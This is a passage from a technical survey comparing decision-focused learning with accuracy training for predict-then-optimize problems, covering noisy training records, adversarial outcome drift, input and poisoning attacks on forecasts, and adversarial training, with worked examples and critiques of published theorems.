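*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this for smooth nonlinear objectives. If the model class contains the truth, the regret of both methods shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ records. With enough data, accuracy training is less likely than DFL to exceed any given level of regret at that scale. This is because regret near the optimum is roughly quadratic in the parameter errors, and no standard estimator has a smaller variance than maximum likelihood in large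 samples. If the model class is wrong, DFL's regret settles at a level no higher than that of accuracy training. The results also cover problems with constraints and features.

In 2025, Elmachtoub and colleagues worked out what happens in between. For a wrong model, the regrets are approximately

$$R_{\text{acc}} \approx \kappa_{\text{acc}} + \frac{A_1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{A_2}{n}, \qquad R_{\text{DFL}} \approx \kappa_{\text{DFL}} + \frac{D_2}{n},$$

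where $\kappa_{\text{DFL}} \le \kappa_{\text{acc}}$ are the levels that remain with unlimited data, and $A_1$, $A_2$ and $D_2$ are random quantities that depend on the sample. DFL has no $1/\sqrt n$ term because it aims at the parameters with the lowest expected cost, where small errors in either direction have almost no effect. Accuracy training aims at other parameters, and there a small error can raise or lower the cost noticeably. If the model is nearly right, however, accuracy training has the smaller $1/n$ term.

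In the booking example, with exponential demand averaging 100 parcels, the $1/n$ terms average about $24/n$ dollars a day for accuracy training and $50/n$ for DFL. If a slightly wrong model added 10 cents a day to the expected regret of accuracy training and left these terms about the same, accuracy training would still have lower expected regret than DFL with fewer than about 260 records, but higher expected regret with more. A small sample is therefore a reason to prefer accuracy training only if the model is good.

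These theorems require a smooth objective and don't cover the choice between routes. In Hu and colleagues' simulations of linear problems, accuracy training had a larger advantage when the model was good, because its regret fell at a faster rate as the data grew.

### Giving less weight to harmful records

Random variation in traffic affects travel times every day, in training and in use. A faulty clock corrupts only some records and doesn't change the true travel times. If the company can check a small sample of trips by hand, it can use them to find which of the other records lead to bad decisions.

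In *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026) weight each training record according to how it affects the decisions of a linear program. The predictor still learns by minimizing squared error, with these weights applied.

The method uses reduced costs, which measure how much the predicted total would rise if the solver moved away from its chosen decision toward a neighboring one. For two routes, the reduced cost is the predicted lead of the chosen route over the other. The decision stays the same as long as all reduced costs are positive. An influence function estimates how the trained parameters would change if one record counted slightly more. Combining the two gives the record's effect on a reduced cost. For a linear predictor, this effect is

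$$\text{RCIF}_j = -\left(\delta^\top r_j\right)\left(x_v^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} x_j\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the direction from the chosen decision to its neighbor, and $r_j$ is the predicted minus the recorded costs of record $j$. The second factor measures how similar the record's features $x_j$ are to those of a checked case, $x_v$, with $\hat\Sigma$ the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ over the training data.

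The main version of the method works as follows:

1. Train the predictor on all the unchecked records and make a decision for each checked case.
2. For each correct decision, find the neighboring decision that would most easily replace it. For each wrong one, consider only neighbors that the checked costs show to be better.
3. Score each record by its average effect on these reduced costs, counting the effect as positive if the decision was right and negative if it was wrong.
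4. Give each record a weight proportional to $e^{\lambda \Psi_j}$, where $\Psi_j$ is its score and $\lambda = 0.05$. Add the checked cases with the highest weight and retrain.
5. Repeat the scoring and retraining, adding up the scores, for five rounds in total.

Suppose there are no features, and the predictor gives 10 minutes for A and 9 for B. A checked trip shows 10 minutes for A and 12 for B, so choosing B was wrong. Training on a faulty record of 10 minutes for A and 3 for B increases B's predicted lead, and that record gets a score of −6. Training on an accurate record of 10 minutes for A and 11 for B reduces the lead, and that record gets a score of 2. After one round, the accurate record has about 1.5 times the weight of the faulty one.

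In the experiments, 30% of the records for random linear programs and 20% of those for the route problem had large random errors. The route problem used a 4×4 grid, 30 features, 400 unchecked records and 100 checked ones. Regret in the table is not normalized, so figures can be compared only within a column.

| Training method | Random linear programs | Routes, degree 1 | Routes, degree 2 | Routes, degree 4 |
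|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all records | 0.356 | 1.003 | 0.572 | 0.348 |
| Accuracy, checked records only | 0.418 | 0.999 | 0.528 | 0.378 |
| SPO+, checked records only | 0.485 | 1.091 | 0.686 | 0.441 |
| Accuracy on all records, then SPO+ on checked ones | 0.367 | 1.004 | 0.541 | 0.320 |
| Reweighting by effect on the SPO+ loss | 0.351 | 0.956 | 0.500 | 0.298 |
| Reweighting by effect on reduced costs | 0.345 | 0.944 | 0.486 | 0.290 |
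| Accuracy, all records without errors | 0.279 | 0.851 | 0.397 | 0.234 |

Excluding the last row, which assumes error-free data, reweighting by reduced costs did best in every column. It removed about 15% of the harm from the faulty records on random linear programs, 39% on routes at degree 1, and about half at degrees 2 and 4. Reweighting by the SPO+ loss came close, so judging records by their effect on decisions provides much of the benefit, whichever measure is used.

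The SPO+ rows add to the evidence on small samples. Training the accuracy-trained predictor further with SPO+ on the checked records made it worse in every column, even at degree 4. In Schutte and colleagues' route tests, SPO+ beat accuracy training with the same number of cases, but those predictors had only 5 features instead of 30, and the true costs were more strongly curved. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, SPO+ helped at degrees 2 and 4 when it started from a predictor trained on all the records, but not at degree 1, where the linear model was right. They did not train SPO+ on the faulty records, so the experiment doesn't show whether such records harm DFL more than accuracy training.

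Their theory covers a different kind of error from the one they tested. They prove that faulty records tend to get lower scores if each error points toward a wrong decision. Such errors resemble deliberate falsification more than the errors of a faulty clock. A random error is as likely to raise a record's score as to lower it, so the method reduces the weight of records whose errors harm decisions but may increase the weight of other faulty records.

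Repeated reweighting did worse than no reweighting when the predictor was a small neural network, probably because influence functions are less accurate for such models and the errors build up. A single-round version, which adds a multiple of each record's score to its original weight, reduced regret from 1.432 to 1.396, compared with 1.345 for error-free data. In a test with 500 unchecked records and 5 to 150 checked ones, ordinary training on all the records was best when very few were checked, reweighting was best at intermediate numbers, and training on the checked records alone was best when many were checked.

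## What happens when an adversary moves the true outcomes?

Even with clean records and a good forecast, the outcome can change after the decision. A hospital orders overflow beds for 100 patients and 110 arrive, or a road closes once the van is on it. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Predict-Then-Optimize Frameworks* (Johnson-Yu, Finocchiaro and colleagues, 2023) compares two-stage learning and DFL under adversarial label drift, the most harmful change of this kind. In its tests, DFL did at least as well as two-stage learning, and clearly better on two of four problems. Training that anticipates the drift helped in some cases, mainly when errors in one direction were much more harmful than errors in the other.

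Mandi and colleagues describe this work in their survey as a study of label noise, but the drift happens only after training.

### The game

Let $f(z, y)$ be the quality of decision $z$ when the true outcome is $y$, with higher values better. The model predicts $\hat y$ from the features, and the solver picks the decision $z^*(\hat y)$ that would be best if the prediction were right. Then an adversary who knows the true outcome $y_0$ and sees the decision moves the outcome by the worst possible amount within a budget $r$:

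$$\epsilon^* \in \arg\min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le r} f(z^*(\hat y),\, y_0 + \epsilon).$$

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits and the other responds. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) uses this order of moves and treats the adversary as a technical device for deriving worst-case guarantees, so the adversary need not be a person. It also proves that a decision's worst case never improves as the adversary's budget grows, because a larger budget still allows every smaller drift.

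Ordinary training ignores the adversary. Johnson-Yu and colleagues propose two versions that don't. Robust DFL maximizes decision quality after the drift, and robust two-stage learning minimizes the prediction error measured against the moved outcomes:

$$\max_w \sum f\left(z^*(m_w(x)),\, y_0 + \epsilon^*\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_w \sum \lVert m_w(x) - (y_0 + \epsilon^*)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $m_w$ is the model with parameters $w$. In both, $\epsilon^*$ is the drift that does most harm to the decision. Johnson-Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Robustness in Decision-Focused Learning as a Stackelberg Game*, an earlier two-page version, classify the first game as zero-sum, since whatever the adversary gains the model loses. The second is general-sum, because the model wants accurate predictions while the adversary wants bad decisions.

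The training algorithm for robust DFL repeats four steps for each training case:

1. Predict the outcome and solve for the decision.
2. Search for the worst drift by projected gradient descent, which changes the outcome in small steps that lower the decision quality and pulls it back whenever it exceeds the budget. Several searches run for each case, since one may stop too early.
3. Compute the quality of the decision under the moved outcome.
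4. Adjust the model to raise that quality, treating the drift as fixed.

Treating the drift as fixed is valid in a zero-sum game. The drift is already the worst one, so the adversary gains almost nothing by adjusting it after a tiny change in the decision. This argument fails in the general-sum game.

### Ordering beds for a demand that may move

In an invented example, true demand is 100 beds and can move by up to 10 in either direction. Each missing bed adds 3 to the loss, and each empty bed adds 1.

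| Beds ordered | Cost if demand is 90 | Cost if demand is 100 | Cost if demand is 110 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 105 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 110 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

Ordering 105 beds halves the worst-case cost, but it costs 5 if demand stays at 100. If demand either stays at 100 or rises to 110, the extra beds lower the average cost when the chance of a rise is above one in four.

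If a missing bed also cost 1, anticipating drift would not lower the worst-case cost. That cost would be 10 for an order of 100 and higher for any other order, because the adversary could move demand in the opposite direction.

The solver orders exactly as many beds as the model predicts, so the model has to predict 105 to protect the hospital, although the true demand is 100. Robust DFL with a perfect model predicts 105, and robust two-stage learning predicts just under 105. As long as the order is below 105, the worst drift is upward and the training target is 110, so raising the prediction from 100 to just under 105 cuts the error from 10 to just over 5. Above 105, the target switches to 90 and the error jumps to more than 15.

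Johnson-Yu and colleagues state that robust two-stage learning with a perfect model predicts the true value, and they use this to prove that robust DFL can be strictly better. The bed example contradicts that statement, so the proof fails.

A difference appears once the model is imperfect. Suppose that, given the features, demand is spread evenly between 90 and 110, and the adversary can then move it by another 10.

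| Training | Beds ordered | Average cost without drift | Average cost with the worst drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 100 | 10 | 32.5 |
| Robust two-stage | 102.5 | 8.1 | 28.1 |
| DFL | 105 | 7.5 | 25 |
| Robust DFL | 110 | 10 | 22.5 |

DFL is trained without any drift, yet it provides three quarters of the protection that robust DFL does. Because shortages cost three times as much as empty beds, it orders enough for three days out of four, and this margin also absorbs part of the drift. Robust two-stage learning provides less protection. Its training stops at 102.5 beds, because the worst drift there is upward on 62.5% of days and downward on the others, which makes the average target 102.5 too. This assumes that training holds the drift fixed at each step. An exact solution of the robust two-stage problem would order 100 beds and provide no protection.

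### When anticipating drift can help

Johnson-Yu and colleagues call a problem $r$-defendable at $y_0$ if some other prediction has a better worst case than the true value:

$$\min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le r} f(z^*(\hat y), y_0+\epsilon) \;>\; \min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le r} f(z^*(y_0), y_0+\epsilon) \quad \text{for some } \hat y .$$

The bed problem is defendable with costs of 3 and 1, but not with equal costs. The paper's Theorem 1 gives a necessary condition for a problem to be defendable. The worst drifts against the decision $z^*(y_0)$ cannot be exactly the set of all drifts of length $r$, so decision quality must be asymmetric around the optimal decision. For an order of 100, a rise of 10 is the only worst drift when the costs are 3 and 1, while a rise of 10 and a fall of 10 are equally bad when the costs are equal.

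The theorem assumes that quality, $f$, is quasiconvex in the prediction and quasiconcave in the outcome. These conditions appear to be printed the wrong way round, because the proof and the minimax theorem that the paper relies on need the reverse. A function is quasiconvex if its value between two points is never above the higher of the values at those points, and quasiconcave if it is never below the lower one. The paper's symmetric example, $1-(z-y)^2$, is concave in both the prediction and the outcome, so it doesn't fully satisfy either version.

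With the condition corrected, Theorem 1 is true but uninformative, because its conclusion holds whether or not a problem is defendable. Every drift shorter than $r$ lies between two drifts of length $r$. If all drifts of length $r$ were equally bad, quasiconvexity would make every shorter drift just as bad, so the worst drifts would never be only those of length $r$.

The theorem is false without the condition. Suppose a hospital can either keep its standard 100 beds, at a cost of 1 for each bed too many or too few, or pay a neighboring hospital a flat 5 to absorb any mismatch. If true demand is 100, the standard beds are best, but a drift of 10 beds in either direction would raise their cost to 10. A prediction of 106 would make the solver choose the flat fee, which costs 5 whatever the demand. Anticipating drift therefore halves the worst-case cost, even though the costs of the standard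 beds are symmetric.

The claim does hold when the decision is to match a quantity and its quality depends only on the size of the error. In those problems, as with equal bed costs, any departure from the true value lets the adversary do more damage. For other problems, one can't rely on symmetry and has to compare the worst cases directly.

### What the ranking theorem adds

Theorem 2 ranks the two robust methods by a modified regret:

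$$\text{Reg}(\hat y, y_0; r) = f(z^*(y_0), y_0) - \min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le r} f(z^*(\hat y), y_0 + \epsilon).$$

The benchmark is the best decision before the drift, so even the best possible prediction usually has some regret. In the bed example with a perfect model, it is 30 for a prediction of 100 and 15 for 105. If $L$ limits how fast quality can change with the decision or the outcome, then

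$$0 \le \text{Reg}(y_{RD}, y_0; r) \le \text{Reg}(y_{RT}, y_0; r) \le 2L\lVert y_{RT} - y_0\rVert + Lr ,$$

where $y_{RD}$ and $y_{RT}$ are the predictions of robust DFL and robust two-stage learning.

The ranking follows from the definitions. Because the benchmark is a constant, robust DFL with a perfect model minimizes the regret that the theorem measures. No other method, including ordinary DFL and accuracy training, can do better by that measure. The theorem does not establish how large the gap is or what happens on new cases with an imperfect model.

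If the corrected shape condition holds, the gap disappears except when there are ties. The game then has an equilibrium in which the decision is the best response to the drift and the drift is the worst one for that decision. By predicting the outcome after this drift, robust two-stage learning has zero prediction error and makes the same decision as robust DFL.

The upper bound holds for any prediction. With $L = 3$, the bound is 30 for a prediction of 100 beds, which matches the real figure, but 60 for a prediction of 105, which is four times the real figure. The bound is lowest when the prediction equals the true value, so it can't be used to show the benefit of a deliberately wrong prediction.

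### Four problems, thirty seeds

Johnson-Yu and colleagues tested all four methods with models too simple for the data, averaging over 30 random seeds. They trained the robust versions with the same drift budget as in the test.

| Problem | Classified as | Result under drift |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hospital beds | Asymmetric | Both DFL versions beat both two-stage versions; robust DFL beat DFL at budgets of 3, 4 and 5 |
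| Choosing the most valuable resources (top-k) | Asymmetric | Both DFL versions beat both two-stage versions; robust DFL varied less than DFL |
| Dividing money between stocks | Symmetric | The robust versions beat the ordinary ones, robust DFL above all |
| Choosing websites for advertisements | Symmetric | All four did about equally well, with DFL slightly ahead of two-stage learning |

Both DFL versions had larger prediction errors than both two-stage versions on every problem. No theorem settles in advance whether ordinary DFL or robust two-stage learning leads to better decisions. Ordinary DFL led to better decisions on both asymmetric problems, although it hadn't trained on any drift. The paper recommends even ordinary DFL over robust two-stage learning for such problems.

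The bed problem's quality formula penalizes having too few beds much more than having too many. It gives about 0.93 for the right number of beds, 0.90 for three too many and 0.33 for three too few. If demand can move by 4, the worst-case quality is 0.04 for an exact forecast and about 0.81 with three extra beds. Both ordinary and robust DFL learned to overestimate demand. This fits the invented example, in which an imperfect model gives ordinary DFL a safety margin that helps against moderate drift. At budgets of 3 and above, robust DFL's larger margin made a statistically significant difference.

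The top-k result is weaker evidence about drift than it seems. According to the paper's appendix, the solver picked just one resource, and the worst drift lowers the value of whichever one it picked by exactly $r$. Drift therefore lowers every method's score by the same amount and doesn't change the gaps between them. DFL leads because the model is crude, fitting a straight line to a true value of $10x^3 - 6.5x$. If the feature $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best-fitting line slopes downward and favors resources near $x = -1$, which are worth about −3.5, while an upward line favors those near $x = 1$, which are worth about 3.5.

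By the same reasoning, perfect training would give DFL and robust DFL equally good models on this problem. Robust DFL's variance was lower, with a highly significant difference at every budget from 0.5 to 2, so this advantage must come from steadier training.

Johnson-Yu and colleagues did not expect the robust versions to help on the stock problem, because they considered its objective symmetric. They attribute the gain to the imperfect model, but drift alone also gives a reason for it. The worst drift against a portfolio $z$ lowers its return by $r\lVert z\rVert$, the same penalty Caunhye and colleagues add to the solver's problem. This loss is largest when all the money is in one stock.

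Suppose two stocks return 5 and 4, the adversary's budget is 3, and the risk penalty is $0.1\lVert z\rVert^2$, as in the paper. An exact forecast puts everything into the first stock, with a worst case of 1.9. A forecast of equal returns splits the money evenly, with a worst case of 2.33. Because the second forecast has a better worst case, the problem is defendable, whatever the form of its risk penalty.

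### Preparing for the wrong amount of drift

The robust versions had an advantage in the main tests because they were trained with the same budget the adversary used in testing. In an appendix, Johnson-Yu and colleagues trained with one budget and tested with another. Robust DFL beat robust two-stage learning in more combinations than it lost, and its lead was larger when the two budgets were close. They attribute the cases where it did worse to defending against drift that did not occur.

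In the bed example with a perfect model, preparing for too little drift is worse than preparing for too much. The table shows the worst-case cost.

| Drift prepared for | Beds ordered | No drift | Drift up to 10 | Drift up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 10 | 105 | 5 | 15 | 45 |
| 20 | 110 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Overestimating the drift by 10 adds 5 to the cost, and underestimating it by 10 adds 15.

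*E2E-AT* (Xu, Wang and Teng, 2024) found a similar imbalance on a simulated power grid. A neural network forecasts electricity demand, the operator schedules the generators, and a second step corrects the schedule once the actual demand is known. Failing to supply customers costs far more than storing surplus power. In the correction step, the adversary changes the susceptance of the transmission lines, which affects how power flows through the grid. Unlike label drift, this attack changes a true condition that the model doesn't predict. The table gives the total operating cost.

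| Training | No change | Worst change, up to 5% | Worst change, up to 10% | Worst change, up to 15% | Random change, up to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFL | 202 | 755 | 2,044 | 3,468 | 656 |
| Robust DFL, prepared for 5% | 212 | 215 | 590 | 1,931 | 313 |
| Robust DFL, prepared for 15% | 214 | 214 | 221 | 453 | 223 |
| Accuracy training on altered inputs | 397 | 1,224 | 2,577 | 3,924 | not tested |

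Preparing for a 15% change in the true outcomes raised the normal cost by 6% and cut the cost of the worst 15% change by 87%. When the change was only 5%, preparing for 15% led to no higher cost than preparing for 5%. But when the change was 15%, preparing for only 5% led to a cost more than four times as high as preparing for 15%. The protection also helped against random changes, which were much less harmful than the worst ones. An operator who expects only random changes would therefore greatly overestimate the danger by looking at the worst case.

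The last row shows the only model in the comparison trained for accuracy. Xu, Wang and Teng trained it to withstand altered inputs, which may have raised its normal cost. Under the worst 15% change, its cost rose by 3,527, compared with 3,267 for ordinary DFL. DFL's relative increase was larger (17-fold against 10-fold) because its normal cost was lower.

### Worst cost or worst regret

The regret in Theorem 2 is measured against a benchmark that stays fixed when the outcome moves. Comparing each decision with the best one for the moved outcome instead can reverse the choice. In the earlier route example, the steady 30-minute route has the better worst-case time, but the usually slower tunnel route has the lower worst-case regret when the benchmark moves with the outcome.

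*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) warns that minimizing worst-case regret may protect less against the worst scenario than trusting the prediction. It also supports using regret with an example in which costs have no upper limit. Every decision then has an infinite worst-case cost, but the worst-case regret stays finite and can still guide the choice.

Yamao, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) train on regret of this second kind in *Robust Decision-Focused Learning via Worst-Case Regret Minimization*. One of their losses allows for measurement errors by taking the worst case over a set of costs around the recorded ones. The other allows for a shift after training by using a Wasserstein ambiguity set. They report lower regret and more stable decisions than with existing robust DFL methods. A hospital that must not run out of beds would still do better to minimize the worst-case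 cost, because being close to the best decision in hindsight is of little use to it.

### Opponents with goals of their own

Real opponents often can't change the true outcomes, but they can exploit a decision based on a wrong prediction. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranger who predicts where elephants will be and commits to a patrol plan. Poachers who know the elephants' real locations see the plan and choose where to strike.

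Handina and colleagues built one such game from the GPS tracks of 15 elephants in Etosha National Park and another from passenger numbers at 123 Manhattan subway stations. Their best method alternates between training for accuracy and training for the defender's payoff. After each phase, it keeps the new model only if the payoff on held-out data has improved. The table gives averages over five training runs, and higher payoffs are better.

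| Training | Elephants: payoff | Elephants: prediction error | Subway: payoff | Subway: prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.83 | 0.11 | −13.6 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy, keeping the model with the best payoff | −0.79 | 0.12 | −13.2 | 0.56 |
| Payoff | −0.40 | 0.43 | −12.8 | 1.10 |
| Alternating | −0.17 | 0.46 | −12.6 | 0.74 |

All three methods that used the payoff outperformed training for accuracy, even though their prediction errors were larger. The alternating method cut the average loss by 79% in the elephant game but only 8% in the subway game. Training on the payoff alone was unreliable in the elephant game, where its standard deviation across runs was 0.48.

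One likely reason is that a small change in the patrol plan can make the poachers switch to another target, so the payoff jumps. Handina and colleagues prove that such switching points are common in one class of games. When each player has $N$ actions and $N$ is large, at least about half of all possible plans lie within $1/(2N)$ of a switching point.

They also prove that in some games a wrong prediction gives a better result than the truth. Apart from ties, this can't happen in the two games they tested, because the solver accounts for the poachers' response, so the true locations lead to the best possible plan. In the bed example, predicting 105 beats predicting the true 100 only because the solver doesn't account for the drift. Given the accurate forecast and the drift budget, the solver would order 105 beds, and the hospital could still use the forecast for other decisions, such as how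 many nurses to schedule.

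## What can an attacker do by altering inputs or training data?

An attacker who can't block a road may still be able to falsify the data used to make the plan. In an evasion attack, someone changes the inputs to a trained predictor, for example by faking the rain readings that the delivery company uses to forecast travel times. In a poisoning attack, someone changes the training data, so the predictor learns a wrong relation between rain and traffic. Neither attack changes the true travel times, whereas adversarial label drift does.

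Small changes to the inputs can do great harm if the attacker chooses them to worsen the decision, but usually do much less if the attacker only tries to make the forecast inaccurate. It is still unclear whether DFL is more vulnerable than accuracy training. None of the studies below tests ordinary versions of both against the same input attack on the decision, and in the poisoning experiments the search often failed to find harmful changes to the training data.

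### False inputs on three problems

*On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (Farhat, 2023) compares ten DFL methods with accuracy training. The ten include SPO+, PFYL, DBB, QPTL, IMLE and MAP. QPTL smooths a linear problem by adding a small quadratic term, IMLE estimates gradients by adding random noise to the predicted costs, and MAP trains the model to score the best decision above other known ones.

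Farhat attacked them with the fast gradient sign method, which changes the features $x$ to

$$\tilde x = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J\right).$$

Each feature moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises $J$. In the prediction attack, $J$ is the prediction error. In the regret attack, it is a surrogate for regret, because regret itself has no useful gradient. Farhat set $\epsilon$ to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.15 on three problems, each in two versions:

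| Problem | Predicted quantity | Model | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | Values of 48 half-hours, based on Irish electricity prices | Linear | Capacity of 60 or 120, with a total weight of 240 |
| Portfolio | Returns of artificial assets | Linear | Degree 1 or 16 |
| Shortest path | Cost of crossing each cell of a map from the video game Warcraft | Convolutional network that reads the map as an image | 12×12 or 24×24 cells |

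On the knapsack problem, the models with the lowest initial regret changed least under the prediction attack and most under the regret attack. SPO+, for example, held up well against the prediction attack and badly against the regret attack at both capacities. Models with high initial regret showed the opposite pattern. On the portfolio and Warcraft problems, all the methods were fairly robust to both attacks.

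Farhat counts a model as robust if its results change little, so a model with high regret can count as robust because its results have less room to worsen. Accuracy training was among the most robust methods at capacity 120, but Farhat tested it only against the prediction attack, leaving out the regret attack because accuracy training has no surrogate for regret. But an attacker doesn't have to use the loss the model was trained on. The SPO+ loss requires only the predicted costs, the true costs and a solver, so Farhat could have used its gradient to attack the accuracy-trained model too.

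### Why the two attacks had opposite effects

In Farhat's explanation, low-regret models have learned what makes a decision good. They retain this when an attack targets their predictions, but they also locate the optimum more accurately, which makes it easier for the regret attack to move them away from it. The attack formula suggests a more mechanical explanation for each result.

For a linear model $\hat c = Wx$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the features is $2W^\top(\hat c - c)$. The prediction attack therefore tends to enlarge the model's existing errors. A decision-focused model's largest errors are often ones that training left uncorrected because they don't affect the decision. If the model overestimates every route's travel time by 3 minutes, the attack will mostly push all the forecasts up further, and the van will take the same route as before.

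In the regret attack, Farhat attacked each method using its own surrogate gradient. A gradient that is useful for training also helps the attacker choose the direction of the perturbation, while a poor one leaves the model with high regret and weakens the attack. The reversal on the knapsack could therefore appear even if all the models were equally vulnerable.

The methods' ranking fits this suspicion. DBB was among the most robust methods at both capacities. Its gradient is zero whenever its two calls to the solver give the same answer, and the attack then leaves the input unchanged. QPTL, whose gradient can nearly vanish away from the point where the decision switches, was among the most robust at capacity 120. A fairer test would attack every model with several surrogates and keep whichever altered input did the most harm.

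### Do good decisions need accurate predictions to be safe?

Farhat proposes that the vulnerable models are those that make good decisions from inaccurate predictions. On the knapsack problem, where the attacks had the clearest effect, all the models had large prediction errors. On the other two problems, the errors were small and the models were robust. On the Warcraft maps, MAP had the largest prediction error and was also the most affected by both attacks.

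This is weak evidence, because the three problems differ in much more than accuracy. Their prediction errors aren't even in comparable units. A typical return in the portfolio problem is about 0.1, while a knapsack value is an electricity price multiplied by 3, 5 or 7, plus random noise of several units.

The hypothesis has less support when methods are compared on the same problem. On the knapsack problem, PFYL, MAP and two ranking methods did best on Farhat's measures of prediction quality under attack, but none of them was among the methods with the most robust decisions overall. On the Warcraft maps, MAP was one of the two best methods by prediction quality, but its decisions worsened the most.

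The hypothesis also can't hold in general for linear problems, because multiplying all the predictions by ten makes them very inaccurate without changing any decision.

What matters is how large the predicted lead of the chosen decision is compared with how strongly the inputs affect that lead. Let $\delta$ be an alternative decision minus the chosen one, so the predicted lead is $\delta^\top W x$. Changing every feature by up to $\epsilon$ can reduce the lead by at most $\epsilon\lVert W^\top\delta\rVert_1$. The alternative can't replace the chosen decision as long as

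$$\delta^\top W x > \epsilon\,\lVert W^\top \delta\rVert_1 .$$

Suppose the highway's lead over the ring road depends on a rain reading between 0 and 1 (numbers invented):

| Model | Predicted lead (minutes) | Effect of the reading on the lead (minutes per unit) | Change needed to switch routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Exaggerates both | 7 | 14 | 0.5 |
| Exaggerates the lead | 7 | 4 | 1.75, which is impossible |
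| Exaggerates the effect of rain | 2 | 14 | 0.14 |

An inaccurate model can thus be safer than an accurate one, equally safe, or much more fragile. If a model exaggerates the effect of rain but this never causes a wrong choice in the training data, decision-focused training may not correct it. In that case Farhat's concern is justified, but we can't tell from the prediction error alone.

### Attacks on electricity forecasts

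In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) tried both kinds of attack on an ordinary forecasting model. The model, a convolutional network, predicts the next day's hourly electricity prices in Germany from forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine and from the previous day's prices. A factory then schedules production for the hours with the lowest predicted prices.

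One attack pushes the price forecast as far as possible from its original values. The other, the mirror attack, pushes the forecast toward an inverted copy of the original, so that expensive hours look cheap. Both alter the inputs in ten small steps and avoid values that would obviously reveal the tampering, such as sunshine at night.

The attack on accuracy changed the forecasts two to three times as much as the mirror attack, but it raised costs far less. Suppose a plant can run at night, when electricity costs €40, or at midday, when it costs €80. If an attack lowers both price forecasts by €30, the plant still runs at night. If it raises the night forecast by €21 and lowers the midday forecast by €21, the plant runs at midday and its electricity costs twice as much, even though the forecast errors are smaller.

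Kortmann and Cramer explain the difference by noting that scaling all the prices up or down doesn't change the best schedule. The attack on accuracy mainly shifts the prices by a similar amount, which is also harmless in their basic model because the plant uses a fixed total of electricity every day.

The table shows what the mirror attack cost four industrial processes in November 2024. An attack strength of 1 is roughly one standard deviation of an input, and Kortmann and Cramer consider 0.1 the highest strength that could go unnoticed.

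| Process | Savings from flexible scheduling | Lost at strength 0.05 | Lost at 0.1 | Lost at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €1,200 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine | €9,000 | €100 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminum | €305,000 | €3,500 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €10,100 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

At an attack strength of 0.1, every process kept at least 93% of its savings from flexible scheduling. At 0.5, flexible scheduling made aluminum production more expensive than running at a constant rate. In summer, however, solar power shapes daily prices so strongly that even the strongest attack couldn't invert the pattern, and flexible scheduling still saved money.

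So an accuracy-trained model is also much more vulnerable to an attack on the decision than to one on the forecast. Farhat's comparison left out the attack that would probably have hurt accuracy-trained models most. The mirror attack is only a rule of thumb, and Kortmann and Cramer expect that attacks tailored more closely to the scheduling problem could do more damage.

They also assume that the attacker knows the forecasting model, which is rarely true in practice. But an attacker may be able to reconstruct it. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) presents a method that needs only the model's decisions. It alternates between finding a predictor that would explain the observed decisions and testing new inputs near the points where that predictor's decisions would change. The scale of the predicted costs never affects a decision, so the method can't recover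 it and the attacker doesn't need it.

Where the forecast also determines which plans are possible, an attack can make a plan fail as well as raise its cost. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) considers false inputs to the demand forecasts that operators use when they restore power after an outage. The operators may then try to reconnect more demand than the grid can carry, causing the restoration to fail. The paper assumes an attacker who can query the forecasting service but knows nothing about the model inside it.

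### Training on attacked inputs

One defense is to train the model on the most harmful inputs an algorithm can find at each step. E2E-AT, which Xu, Wang and Teng tested against changes to a power grid, can train against input attacks and grid changes together.

Their input attacks can change each weather reading, scaled from 0 to 1, by up to 0.03. The table gives the total operating cost. "Mixed" means training used both altered and unaltered cases.

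| Training | No attack | Inputs, 0.01 | Inputs, 0.02 | Inputs, 0.03 | Inputs, 0.03, and grid, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFL | 202 | 654 | 1,189 | 1,792 | 5,214 |
| DFL, prepared for inputs 0.02, mixed | 203 | 439 | 790 | 1,247 | 4,931 |
| DFL, prepared for inputs 0.03 | 239 | 449 | 705 | 1,022 | 4,507 |
| DFL, prepared for inputs 0.03 and grid 15%, mixed | 239 | 429 | 666 | 978 | 1,054 |
| Accuracy training, prepared for inputs 0.03 | 437 | 654 | 886 | 1,126 | 4,624 |

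Without protection, changing the readings by 1% of their range more than tripled the cost. Mixed training against changes of 0.02 cut the cost of that attack by a third and raised the normal cost by less than 1%. Preparing for grid changes as well gave the best protection even when only the inputs changed, presumably because both attacks do damage by causing power shortages, and scheduling some spare power helps against either.

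The table compares DFL with accuracy training when both were trained against input changes of 0.03, but it includes no ordinary accuracy-trained model. DFL had the lower cost at every attack strength, but under the strongest input attack its cost rose by 783, compared with 689 for accuracy training, which reduced its lead from 198 to 103. Accuracy training was at a disadvantage because it was trained against attacks on the forecast but tested against attacks on the operating cost.

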